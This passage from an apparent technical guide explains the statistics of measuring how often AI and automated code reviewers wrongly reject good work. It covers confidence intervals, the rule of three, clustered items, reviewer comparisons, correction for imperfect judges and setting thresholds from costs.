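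Many evaluations use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 18 acceptances out of 20, it gives 77 to 103 percent, which has an impossible upper limit. For 20 out of 20, it gives an interval of zero width, wrongly implying certainty that the reviewer never rejects good work. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found both faults in results from a real benchmark of 20 questions. In their simulations with 100 items, the formula's 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

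Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval wider than necessary and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from 70 to 97 percent for 18 out of 20. The difference is small, and a team that wants to show its reviewer is safe to use may prefer the wider, exact interval. The Python library SciPy calculates both the exact and the Wilson intervals.

Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the best results in this field, rejecting 2 of the 114 correct modules in Mahmud's benchmark, or 1.8 percent. The exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 6.2 percent, so the true rate could still be 5 percent.

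### When the reviewer rejects nothing

A reviewer that accepts every item in the control set may still reject some good work. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* notes that the drug may still cause the effect, but that the result limits how common the effect can be.

If the true false rejection rate is *p*, the reviewer accepts all *n* items with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5 percent:

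*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 20 items, the formula gives 13.9 percent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − *p* is about −*p* when *p* is small, so the formula reduces to *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This approximation, called the rule of three, gives 15 percent for 20 items and becomes more accurate as the set grows. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30.

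The same formula gives the number of items a team needs. If the reviewer rejects none of *n* independent items, the bound is below 5 percent when 0.95ⁿ is less than 0.05. The value of 0.95ⁿ is 0.051 for 58 items and 0.048 for 59, so the team needs 59. For a bound below 1 percent, it needs 299 items, again with no rejections.

The rule of three gives a one-sided 95 percent bound. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent for error at the upper end, so its upper limit is closer to 3.7/*n*. For 20 items, the exact limit is 16.8 percent. For a one-sided bound at 99 percent confidence, the numerator is 4.6. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that being able to choose the confidence level can be useful in preliminary work, where the rule of three is too rigid.

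*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, also applies the rule to subgroups such as age bands. Suppose a control set has 20 short functions, 20 long functions and 20 patches, and the reviewer accepts all 60. The upper bound on the over-rejection rate is 4.9 percent for the whole set but 13.9 percent for each kind of work, so a team that wants a tighter bound for patches needs more than 20 of them.

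### What sets of different sizes can show

The table gives the upper bound if the reviewer rejects nothing, the exact interval if it rejects 10 percent of the items, and the probability that a reviewer would accept every item, for three different true rejection rates.

| Items | Upper bound if none rejected | 95% interval if 10% rejected | Accepts all, true rate 1% | Accepts all, true rate 5% | Accepts all, true rate one third |
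|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 0.3% to 44.5% | 90% | 60% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 1.2% to 31.7% | 82% | 36% | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 3.3% to 21.8% | 61% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% to 17.6% | 37% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 6.8% to 14.0% | 5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Twenty items are enough to detect a reviewer that rejects a third of good work. If a reviewer rejects four or more of them, the exact confidence interval excludes a true rejection rate of 5 percent. A reviewer with a true rate of one third has a 94 percent chance of rejecting that many. Several models in the earlier experiments had rates this high, so a small set is a worthwhile first test.

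Twenty artefacts are too few to show that a reviewer's false-rejection rate is as low as 1 percent. A reviewer with that rate would accept all twenty 82 percent of the time, but one with a 5 percent rate would also do so 36 percent of the time. The confidence interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of artefacts, so halving its width takes about four times as many.

Requiring no rejections at all is also hard on good reviewers. One with a true rate of 1 percent has only a 55 percent chance of accepting all 59 items, so it would fail the test almost half the time. The team can allow a few rejections if it uses a larger set:

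| Rejections allowed | Items needed for a bound below 5% | Chance that a reviewer with a true rate of 1% passes | Items needed for a bound below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 773 |

The team has to choose a row before the run. If it starts with 59 items, sees one rejection and then adds 34 more to use the next row, the reviewer gets two chances to pass. This raises the risk of passing a bad reviewer above 5 percent.

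Wrong labels also raise the measured rate, so a team that wants to certify a rate of 1 percent needs labels with an error rate well below that.

### Variants and repeated runs

All these calculations assume that verdicts are independent. Valid variants of one task break this assumption because a reviewer that misreads the requirement may reject all of them, so ten rejected variants may reflect a single mistake. In VerifierBench, most false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task.

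Statisticians describe this dependence with a correlation, *r*, between the verdicts on two items from the same task. If the reviewer rejects a share *p* of all items, the probability that it rejects both of two such items is:

*p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*)

Suppose the reviewer rejects 20 percent of all items. If its verdicts within a task are independent, *r* is 0 and it rejects both variants in 4 percent of pairs. If it always gives both variants the same verdict, *r* is 1 and it rejects both in 20 percent of pairs. If it rejects both in 12 percent of pairs, halfway between 4 and 20, *r* is 0.5.

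The design effect shows how much information the dependence costs. With *m* items per task, it is:

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the number of independent items that would be equally informative. For 12 tasks with 10 variants each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 120 items are as informative as about 22 independent ones.

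More variants would hardly help. With 100 variants per task, the 1,200 items would be worth 23.8 independent ones, and no number of variants could take the figure above 24, which is the number of tasks divided by *r*. More tasks do help:

| 120 items arranged as | Design effect if *r* = 0.5 | Equivalent independent items |
|---|---|---|
| 12 tasks with 10 variants each | 5.5 | 22 |
| 40 tasks with 3 variants each | 2.0 | 60 |
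| 60 tasks with 2 variants each | 1.5 | 80 |
| 120 tasks with 1 solution each | 1.0 | 120 |

Variants are still useful for finding particular errors, but a team that wants a precise overall rate gets more from new tasks.

The correlation between items in the same task is hard to know in advance, and a run with no rejections gives no information about it. If the reviewer accepts all 120 items in the 12 tasks, treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 2.5 percent on the over-rejection rate. The bound rises to about 13 percent using the design effect with *r* = 0.5, and to 22 percent with the most cautious choice, which is to treat each task as one item.

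Verdicts from repeated runs on the same item are also correlated, often more strongly. When Mahmud had models judge each module five times, they gave 93 to 94 percent of the modules the same verdict every time. With a correlation of 0.9, five runs on each of 20 items produce 100 verdicts but only as much information as single verdicts on 22 independent items. Repetition shows how stable the verdicts are and improves the estimate of the over-rejection rate on those 20 items, but it adds little information about other good work.

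The design effect helps with planning but doesn't guarantee an accurate interval afterwards. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks with several questions about each text. With few questions, the normal-approximation formula gave poor intervals even after a standard correction for clustering, while a Bayesian model that estimated the variation between texts gave accurate intervals. It is simpler to calculate the overall rate from one artefact per task, chosen before the run, and report the other variants separately. For a similar reason, Mahmud kept only one pair of modules per design.

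### Eight files, each reviewed three times

Ignoring this dependence can make an uncertain result look firm. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared versions of an AI code reviewer on eight files with planted defects. Each version reviewed every file three times. The single-pass version found the defect in 14 of 24 reviews. A version that took a second look and revised its own list of findings found it in 22 of 24.

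Kwon first used Fisher's exact test, treating the 24 reviews by each version as independent, and got a *p*-value of 0.017. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance 1.7 percent of the time. By convention, a *p*-value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

But the three reviews of a file tended to have the same outcome. Across three versions of the reviewer and eight files, 17 of the 24 sets of three reviews had either found the defect every time or missed it every time. The results file by file were:

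| File | Found with one pass | Found with two passes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| g02 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
| g03 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| g04 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| h01 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| h02 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | +1 |
| h03 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| h04 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +1 |
| h05 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +2 |

Kwon then used a permutation test that treats each file as one unit. If the two versions are equally good, the difference for any file could just as easily have gone the other way. Three of the differences are zero, so reversing them changes nothing. The other five can each be positive or negative, which gives 2⁵ = 32 equally likely combinations. A total as far from zero as the observed +8 occurs only when all five are positive or all five are negative. The *p*-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

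This experiment measured how often the reviewers caught planted defects, but the arithmetic would be the same for eight good functions with three variants each. The two-pass version did at least as well on every file. Eight files are too few to rule out chance, but the result doesn't show that the versions are equally good either. Kwon also ran a sign test, which counts how many files favour each version and ignores the size of the differences. With eight files, its *p*-value falls below 0.05 only if at least six files differ, all in the same direction. Kwon calculates that 12 files would give an 80 percent chance of a significant result if the better version wins on 60 percent of files and never loses, and that 25 files would be needed if it wins on only 30 percent.

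Much of the difference seems to have come from variation between runs. The two versions used identical prompts until the second pass, but by then the two-pass version had already found 20 defects, compared with 14 for the other version. The second pass added only two. Kwon did not confirm that the model version and settings were also identical, so differences in these may explain some of the gap.

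Kwon applies the same caution to a result with no errors. One version made 178 claims about the code, and the model that scored them judged none false. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.7 percent, and a two-sided interval gives 2.1 percent, the figure Kwon reports. But the claims came from repeated reviews of the same eight files, and Kwon declines to treat that figure as a limit on the true error rate.

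### Comparing two reviewers on the same items

A team that wants to choose between two reviewers should give both of them the same artefacts and keep every verdict. Suppose reviewers A and B each judge 60 unrelated good functions:

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 47 | 1 | 48 |
| **A rejects** | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| **Total** | 56 | 4 | 60 |

Reviewer A rejects 20 percent of the functions and B rejects 6.7 percent. Their separate 95 percent intervals are 11 to 32 percent and 2 to 16 percent. The overlap doesn't show whether the reviewers differ, because the intervals don't account for both reviewers judging the same functions.

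McNemar's test uses only the ten functions on which the reviewers disagree. The 50 on which they agree add the same number of rejections to both totals, so they can't show which reviewer rejects more. If the two have the same false rejection rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A is the one that rejects in nine of the ten. The probability of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, is:

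2 × (1 + 10) ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.021

This is reasonably strong evidence that A rejects more good work. If the team had treated the verdicts as coming from two separate sets of 60 functions and used Fisher's exact test, the *p*-value would have been 0.058. Having both reviewers judge the same functions makes the comparison more precise because a function that is hard for one reviewer is often hard for the other.

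The totals alone aren't enough for McNemar's test. A could reject 12 functions and B four with different amounts of overlap:

| Rejected by both | Rejected by A only | Rejected by B only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 0.077 |

Readers therefore cannot run the test if a report gives only the two false rejection rates. The test also requires the items to be independent. If the 60 functions were five variants of each of 12 tasks, A's nine extra rejections might all come from two tasks. The team would then have to compare the reviewers task by task, as Kwon did file by file.

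The same test can compare two prompts or two versions of one reviewer. Mahmud used it to compare the default prompt with the one that asks for reasoning first. GPT-5.4's accuracy over all 228 modules rose from 83.8 to 88.6 percent, with a *p*-value of 0.043. But Mahmud tested twelve models, and with that many tests, one or more *p*-values may fall below 0.05 by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on. GPT-5.4's was the fourth smallest, so the correction multiplied it by nine, to 0.39. The improvements for GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 remained significant. A team that tries a dozen prompts on one control set and keeps the best needs the same correction, or a fresh set of good artefacts to test the winner on.

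## What does an acceptance rate mean?

In the first example, the reviewer accepted 18 of 20 good functions. This acceptance rate of 90 percent estimates the chance that this reviewer, with this prompt and these inputs, accepts good work like that in the set. It doesn't give the chance that a rejected function is defective, and it may not hold for the same model in another set-up.

Changing what the reviewer sees can change the acceptance rate a great deal. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested language models that oversee other systems' work and read excerpts from the material behind it. The models wrongly rejected correct work 592 times when the excerpts weren't labelled with the option they described, and 342 times when they were. In about 60 percent of the 592 cases, the model wrote that it couldn't tell which option an excerpt referred to, and no model wrote this once the labels were added.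 In some of the remaining rejections, the model treated a criterion that no excerpt confirmed as one that the work had failed.

The rate is also an average, so it can hide large differences between tasks. Yin and colleagues found that most false rejections in VerifierBench came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Submitting a different correct solution to one of these programs won't help.

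A reviewer that accepts everything has an acceptance rate of 100 percent, so an acceptance rate should be read alongside a catch rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a real product close to this extreme, in which an automated gate checks the conversations of an AI agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. The gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. It fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a fixed rule, so it would probably accept every item in a control set of good conversations. A language model in the same system had noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate didn't use those notes. A team therefore needs to measure whichever component makes the final decision.

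### How far to trust a rejection

The probability that a rejected artefact is really defective depends on the defect share, the proportion of defective artefacts in the work that the reviewer receives. Suppose a reviewer catches 95 percent of defects and accepts 90 percent of good work. If 100 of 1,000 artefacts are defective, it rejects 95 of those and 90 of the 900 good ones, so only 95 of its 185 rejections, or 51 percent, are correct.

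If only 20 of the 1,000 are defective, the reviewer rejects 19 of those and 98 of the 980 good ones. Now 19 of 117 rejections are right, or 16 percent. The reviewer hasn't changed, but there are fewer defects to find and more good artefacts to reject by mistake. With catch rate *C*, false rejection rate *F* and defect share *x*, the share of rejections that are right is:

*Cx* ÷ (*Cx* + *F*(1 − *x*))

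The table applies this formula to a catch rate of 95 percent.

| False rejection rate | Rejections right, 50% of work defective | Rejections right, 10% defective | Rejections right, 2% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 51% | 16% |
| 5% | 95% | 68% | 28% |
| 1% | 99% | 91% | 66% |

When defects are rare, catching more of them does little to make rejections more trustworthy. If 2 percent of artefacts are defective and the reviewer rejects 10 percent of the good ones, raising the catch rate from 95 to 100 percent increases the share of rejections that are correct only from 16 to 17 percent. Lowering the false rejection rate to 1 percent instead increases that share to 66 percent.

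Many benchmarks contain equal numbers of good and defective artefacts, which makes rejections look more reliable than they will be on ordinary work. In a mature project where most proposed changes are sound, a reviewer with a 10 percent false rejection rate may be wrong most of the times it rejects a change.

A team can also directly measure how often the reviewer's rejections are wrong by having people check a random sample of them. In a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, project maintainers examined 31 AI-written patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of the 27 issues. METR did not choose the patches at random, and even a random sample would not have shown that the tests seldom reject valid patches. When invalid patches greatly outnumber valid ones, most rejections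 can be correct even if the tests reject many of the valid patches.

### A verifier for customer-service agents

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) studies a verifier, a reviewer that decides whether an agent has completed its task. The agents handled simulated retail requests such as refunds and order changes. The verifier ran on the same model as the agent. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and could not look at the shop's database. A hidden oracle separately determined whether the agent had achieved the right result.

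The verifier rejected 83 of 137 invalid outcomes and 16 of 92 correct ones, so its catch rate was 61 percent and its false rejection rate was 17 percent. Of its 99 rejections, 83 were right, or 84 percent. But 60 percent of the outcomes in this experiment were invalid. If the verifier had the same two error rates in a shop where 10 percent of outcomes were invalid, only 28 percent of its rejections would be right:

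0.606 × 0.10 ÷ (0.606 × 0.10 + 0.174 × 0.90) ≈ 0.28

The error rates may not transfer either. In a smaller experiment with airline bookings, the verifier again caught 61 percent of invalid outcomes (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41 percent of correct ones (7 of 17). At those rates, if 10 percent of outcomes were defective, 14 percent of rejections would be right. The 41 percent rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 17 outcomes, and its exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from 18 to 67 percent.

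In retail, the verifier also rejected a smaller share of both correct and invalid outcomes when the agents had plans, memory and a chance to repair their work. It rejected 5 of 51 correct outcomes (10 percent) and 38 of 91 invalid ones (42 percent). A change in the system that produces the work can therefore alter both rates even if the reviewer stays the same. Zhang, Xu and Chen did not test why the rates fell. One possibility is that the agents' final messages looked different, since the verifier based its decision on little else.

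### Estimating the defect share from the rejection rate

The share of work that a reviewer rejects is usually a poor estimate of the share that is defective. In the example with 1,000 artefacts and a defect share of 10 percent, the reviewer rejected 18.5 percent. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from imperfect tests:

defect share = (observed rejection rate − false rejection rate) ÷ (catch rate − false rejection rate)

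For that example, the correction gives (0.185 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.10, the true share. If the same reviewer rejects 11.7 percent of the next 1,000 artefacts, the raw rejection rate has fallen by a little more than a third, but the corrected defect share has fallen by four fifths, from 10 to 2 percent. The raw rate understates the improvement because false rejections hardly change when defects become rarer.

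*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction for results that depend on a language model's verdicts, and shows how to calculate a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in all three measured rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) studies the same estimator and derives its distribution in large samples.

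The uncertainty in the estimated share of defective artefacts can be much larger than one would expect from the number reviewed. Suppose the reviewer rejects 185 of 1,000 artefacts, but the team estimated its false rejection rate from 2 rejections among 20 good artefacts and its catch rate from 19 catches among 20 defective ones. The interval from Lee and colleagues then runs from 0 to 20 percent. Reviewing more new work would barely narrow it, since most of the uncertainty comes from the control set. If the team had instead seen 30 rejections among 300 good artefacts, the interval would run from about 5 to 16 percent.

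Most of the work in this example is good, so most of the labelling effort is best spent on good artefacts. Under an approximate rule from Lee and colleagues, the control set here should have about six good artefacts for each defective one. These proportions don't need to match those of the incoming work. The correction remains valid when the share of defective work changes, as long as the reviewer's error rates stay the same.

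Kim and colleagues used the correction in their study of reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, in which GPT-5.4 classified pairs of criticisms by whether they made the same point. On pairs that people had labelled, it correctly classified 87.1 percent of the matching pairs and 96.8 percent of the others. The formula is the same, with matching pairs in place of defects. If the model classifies 6 percent of pairs as matching, the corrected share is (0.06 − 0.032) ÷ (0.871 − 0.032), or 3.3 percent. A raw share of 20 percent would stay at 20 percent, because the missed matches and the false ones would cancel out. Kim and colleagues published both raw and corrected figures and found that their main conclusions held with either.

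### When the correction breaks down

The denominator of the formula is the catch rate minus the false rejection rate, which equals the summed score if the reviewer never abstains. If it is close to zero, a small error in any of the rates causes a large error in the result. If it is exactly zero, the formula has no answer. For example, the coffee brand's gate rejects none of the good conversations and none of the ones with defects it can't detect, so the calculation for those defects becomes 0 ÷ 0. Zhang, Wang and Lei point out that a rejection rate of zero from such a gate gives no information about how many defects there are.

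The formula can also give a negative defect share. Suppose a team measures a false rejection rate of 10 percent on its control set, but the reviewer rejects only 7 percent of everyday work. With a catch rate of 95 percent, the formula gives −3.5 percent. Either the measured 10 percent was too high by chance, or the control set is harder than everyday work. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of whether recommended items exist in a catalogue, three of four corrected results for films were below zero. The judge's specificity for films was estimated from three labelled items, and the study kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

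A reviewer's rejection rate on everyday work can be used to check the control set. If a reviewer rejects 3 percent of incoming work and at least half of that work is good, it wrongly rejects at most 6 percent of the good work. A much higher false rejection rate on the control set would mean that the set doesn't represent everyday work.

Comparisons between two sources of work are less reliable, because a reviewer may judge one source more accurately than the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but Mistral Large's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, applied with the same error rates for both models, put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points.

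The judge's summed score was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the two models needed separate error rates. Using separate rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ did better. This method starts with the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's verdicts, which get less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

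Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates separately for each source, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when the rates differ between sources or the summed score is low. A team comparing two code generators would therefore need to include good and defective artefacts from both.

Sometimes it is better to use human labels alone than to add automated verdicts. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to give a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough.

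### Maintainers and 47 merged patches

People also reject work that a project has accepted. In its March 2026 study, METR had four active maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them. It mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which were which. The maintainers approved 32 of the 47 human patches (68 percent).

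METR treats this 68 percent figure as a baseline for noise in the maintainers' decisions and divides each AI model's approval rate by it. If maintainers approve 34 percent of a model's patches, the normalised score is 0.34 ÷ 0.68, or 50 percent. On average, the models' raw approval rates were 34.9 percentage points below their scores on the automated tests. Normalising reduced the gap to 24.2 points.

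This division is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction. It gives the true share of mergeable patches if maintainers approve 68 percent of mergeable patches and no unmergeable ones. If they also approved 10 percent of unmergeable patches, the true share for the same model would be (0.34 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 41 percent. The division also depends on maintainers being equally likely to reject mergeable patches by AI models and by humans.

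The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its exact 95 percent interval is 53 to 81 percent, and would probably be wider if it accounted for the same four people making all the decisions. Over that range, a raw approval rate of 34 percent adjusts to between 42 and 64 percent, and the average gap of 24.2 points could be between about 15 and 30 points. METR states that its published intervals do not include this uncertainty. Even a 15-point gap is substantial, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

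It is less clear why the maintainers rejected almost a third of the merged patches. METR suggests that personal judgement matters in the last stage of a review. On average, the maintainers thought the human patches were about 90 percent of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85 percent of them as at least 80 percent of the way there. About seven patches had lower ratings. If the maintainers rejected all seven, they also rejected eight that they considered nearly finished. Personal judgement plausibly explains those eight rejections, but it is a less convincing explanation for the other seven.

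The maintainers were reviewing old work, so they may have rejected some patches for not following conventions that the project adopted later. They may have rejected others because the patches belonged to earlier versions of the projects, which meant they couldn't use the automated tests and style checks that normally run on each change. METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests, but a cautious maintainer may still have wanted to see the results. However, some maintainers may have recognised a merged patch, which would have raised the approval rate.

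The study can't separate these causes. Having two maintainers of the same project review each patch would help, because changed standards or missing context would affect both, while differences in personal judgement would make them disagree. Restoring the automated checks for a random half of the patches would show how much those checks matter.

An automated reviewer should not be expected to match the 68 percent figure. A merged patch is not necessarily verified-good, and a reviewer that also approved 68 percent of these patches might reject different ones than the maintainers did. The figure also does not justify rejecting good work when the reviewer is only checking whether the code works, because the maintainers also judged style and quality.

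### When several reviewers must all approve

Some teams send every artefact through several reviewers, such as one for correctness, one for security and one for style, and accept it only if all of them approve. Each reviewer adds its own false rejections. If the reviewers make errors independently, their combined acceptance rate for good work is the product of their individual rates, so three reviewers that each accept 90 percent of good work will together accept 0.9³, or about 73 percent.

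| Number of reviewers | Good work accepted if each accepts 90% | If each accepts 95% | If each accepts 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

To accept 90 percent of good work overall, five independent reviewers would each need to accept about 98 percent.

When automated reviewers share errors, as they often do, multiplying their acceptance rates gives the wrong combined rate. If an artefact must pass three reviewers that each reject 10 percent of good artefacts, together they accept 90 percent of good artefacts when they all reject the same ones, but only 70 percent when no two reject the same one. The separate acceptance rates aren't enough to determine where in this range the combined rate falls.

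Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much models' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The design-effect formula from the previous section then gives the number of independent votes that the panel was worth:

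9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent models with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs. People probably found some of these pairs ambiguous too, but differences in difficulty explained little of the shortfall in accuracy. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar overlap among ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

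These two studies did not involve code review, so the correlations may not carry over, but they show how the arithmetic would change. Suppose two reviewers each reject 10 percent of good work and catch 80 percent of defects, with a correlation of 0.39 for both kinds of error. An artefact fails if either reviewer rejects it.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.39 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
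| Good work rejected | 19% | 15.5% | 10% |
| Defects caught | 96% | 90% | 80% |

When reviewers share errors, a chain of them rejects less good work than multiplying their individual acceptance rates would suggest, but it also catches fewer defects. Running the whole chain on one control set and some defective artefacts, then counting how many of each pass every reviewer, gives the real rates.

Agreement in everyday use cannot replace testing on a control set. *Multi-Agent Screening* (Chang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a conference where three AI reviewers together select 200 of 1,000 papers. Human experts read those 200 and accept 120. The experts never see the other 800, so the reviewers may have found every acceptable paper or, if all 800 were acceptable, only 120 of 920 (13 percent). The three reviewers could also agree perfectly because they share a prejudice.

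If few of the 120 papers had more than one supporter, there are probably many good papers that nobody picked. With the counts that Chang and Zhang chose, at least 150 acceptable papers are missing, provided that one reviewer liking a paper doesn't make another less likely to like it. Finding the number without this assumption requires reading a random sample of the rejected papers. Reading 192 of the 800 would estimate the number of acceptable papers among them to within 50, with 95 percent confidence.

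### Setting an acceptable rate from the costs

No single acceptance rate is good enough for every use. It depends on what each error costs and how often defects occur. Suppose that a defect costs an extra two hours if the reviewer misses it, and that a false rejection wastes 30 minutes. A reviewer saves time compared with accepting everything if:

*x* × *C* × 120 > (1 − *x*) × *F* × 30

With a catch rate of 85 percent and a defect share of 10 percent, this holds for any false rejection rate below 38 percent. If only 2 percent of the work is defective, the limit falls to 6.9 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a reviewer's false rejection rate is below 6.9 percent, the team needs 42 independent good artefacts with no rejections, or a larger set to allow for some.

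Even if a threshold saves time overall, a different one may save more. The table applies these times to the invented suspicion scores from the earlier example and shows the time lost to both kinds of error per 100 artefacts.

| Reject at a score of | Minutes lost, 10% defective | Minutes lost, 2% defective |
|---|---|---|
| Never reject | 1,200 | 240 |
| 8 or more | 720 | 144 |
| 6 or more | 555 | 231 |
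| 5 or more | 450 | 330 |
| 3 or more | 1,005 | 1,041 |

A threshold of 5 has the highest summed score and is the best choice when 10 percent of the work is defective. When 2 percent is defective, a threshold of 5 wastes more time than having no reviewer, and a threshold of 8 is best. The recommendation of 8 is uncertain because it relies on the reviewer rejecting none of 20 good functions at that threshold. If the reviewer actually rejects 5 percent of good work at that threshold, using it would lose 291 minutes per 100 artefacts, which is also worse than having no reviewer.

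A calculation that leaves out the cost of false rejections can favour a reviewer that does more harm than good. Zhang, Xu and Chen valued their verifier by the losses it avoided in rejecting invalid outcomes. They tried values of $1, $5 and $20 for a correct outcome and losses of $2 and $200 for accepting an invalid one. But they counted a correct outcome as a success even if the verifier had rejected it, and they acknowledge that the cost of withholding correct work needs to be counted separately.

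These counts allow a rough estimate of that cost. In retail, the verifier stopped 83 invalid outcomes and withheld 16 correct ones. If each invalid outcome would have lost $2, the verifier avoided $166 in losses. If each correct outcome is worth $20 and loses all its value when rejected, the verifier also destroyed $320 in value. At $5 per correct outcome, it would have destroyed $80, less than it saved. If each invalid outcome would have lost $200, the verifier comes out ahead at either value. In practice, a rejected outcome may keep some of its value if a person can approve it later. The avoided losses may also be smaller, because the verifier acts after the agent has finished and can't undo a refund that has already gone out.

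Some teams can't put a price on a false rejection, because a single good artefact may be a discovery that nobody will make again. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, propose setting a ceiling on the false rejection rate and then catching as many defects as possible within it. They have AI-written mathematical proofs in mind, where valid solutions are rare and experts must read whatever the reviewer accepts. If a share *p* of the solutions is valid, the number that experts read for each valid one they receive is:

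1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *C*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *F*))

Suppose that 2 percent of solutions are valid. Without a reviewer, experts read 50 solutions for each valid one. A reviewer that catches 80 percent of invalid solutions and falsely rejects 5 percent of valid ones reduces this to 11.3. Raising the catch rate to 90 percent reduces it to 6.2. If the catch rate stays at 80 percent and the false rejection rate rises to 10 percent, the experts' workload barely changes, to 11.9, but twice as many valid solutions are lost. Experts who tracked only their workload would therefore miss this loss, which is the more serious problem.

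To catch more errors within a ceiling, Nie and colleagues split the review into two stages. A model first searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors. A validator then decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The reviewer rejects a solution only if the validator confirms such an error. The table compares this method with repeated voting by the same model, gpt-oss-120b, on Putnam100, a set of competition mathematics problems.

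| Ceiling on false rejections | Invalid solutions caught by voting | Caught by the two-stage method | Caught with a specially trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.8% |
| 5% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| 10% | 45.5% | 77.9% | 92.3% |

The untrained validator caught no errors when it was allowed no false rejections, but it became useful when the limit on false rejections was 5 percent. These limits apply to the solutions in the benchmark. Nie and colleagues set aside the problem of choosing a threshold that will keep false rejections equally low on new work, although they suggest estimating it from a small sample.

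## How is a control set kept valid over time?

A good item can stop being good without anyone editing it, for example when a new version of Python removes a function it calls. If the team leaves it in the set, the measured false rejection rate will be too high. The rate can also become too low if the reviewer was trained on the items or if someone adjusted its prompt until they passed.

### The record for each item

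A record should let someone who wasn't involved repeat the verification. For the function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Specification | "Return the largest number in a non-empty list and leave the list unchanged", version 2 |
| Exact version | Hash of the file (a short code that changes if any character does), Python 3.13 |
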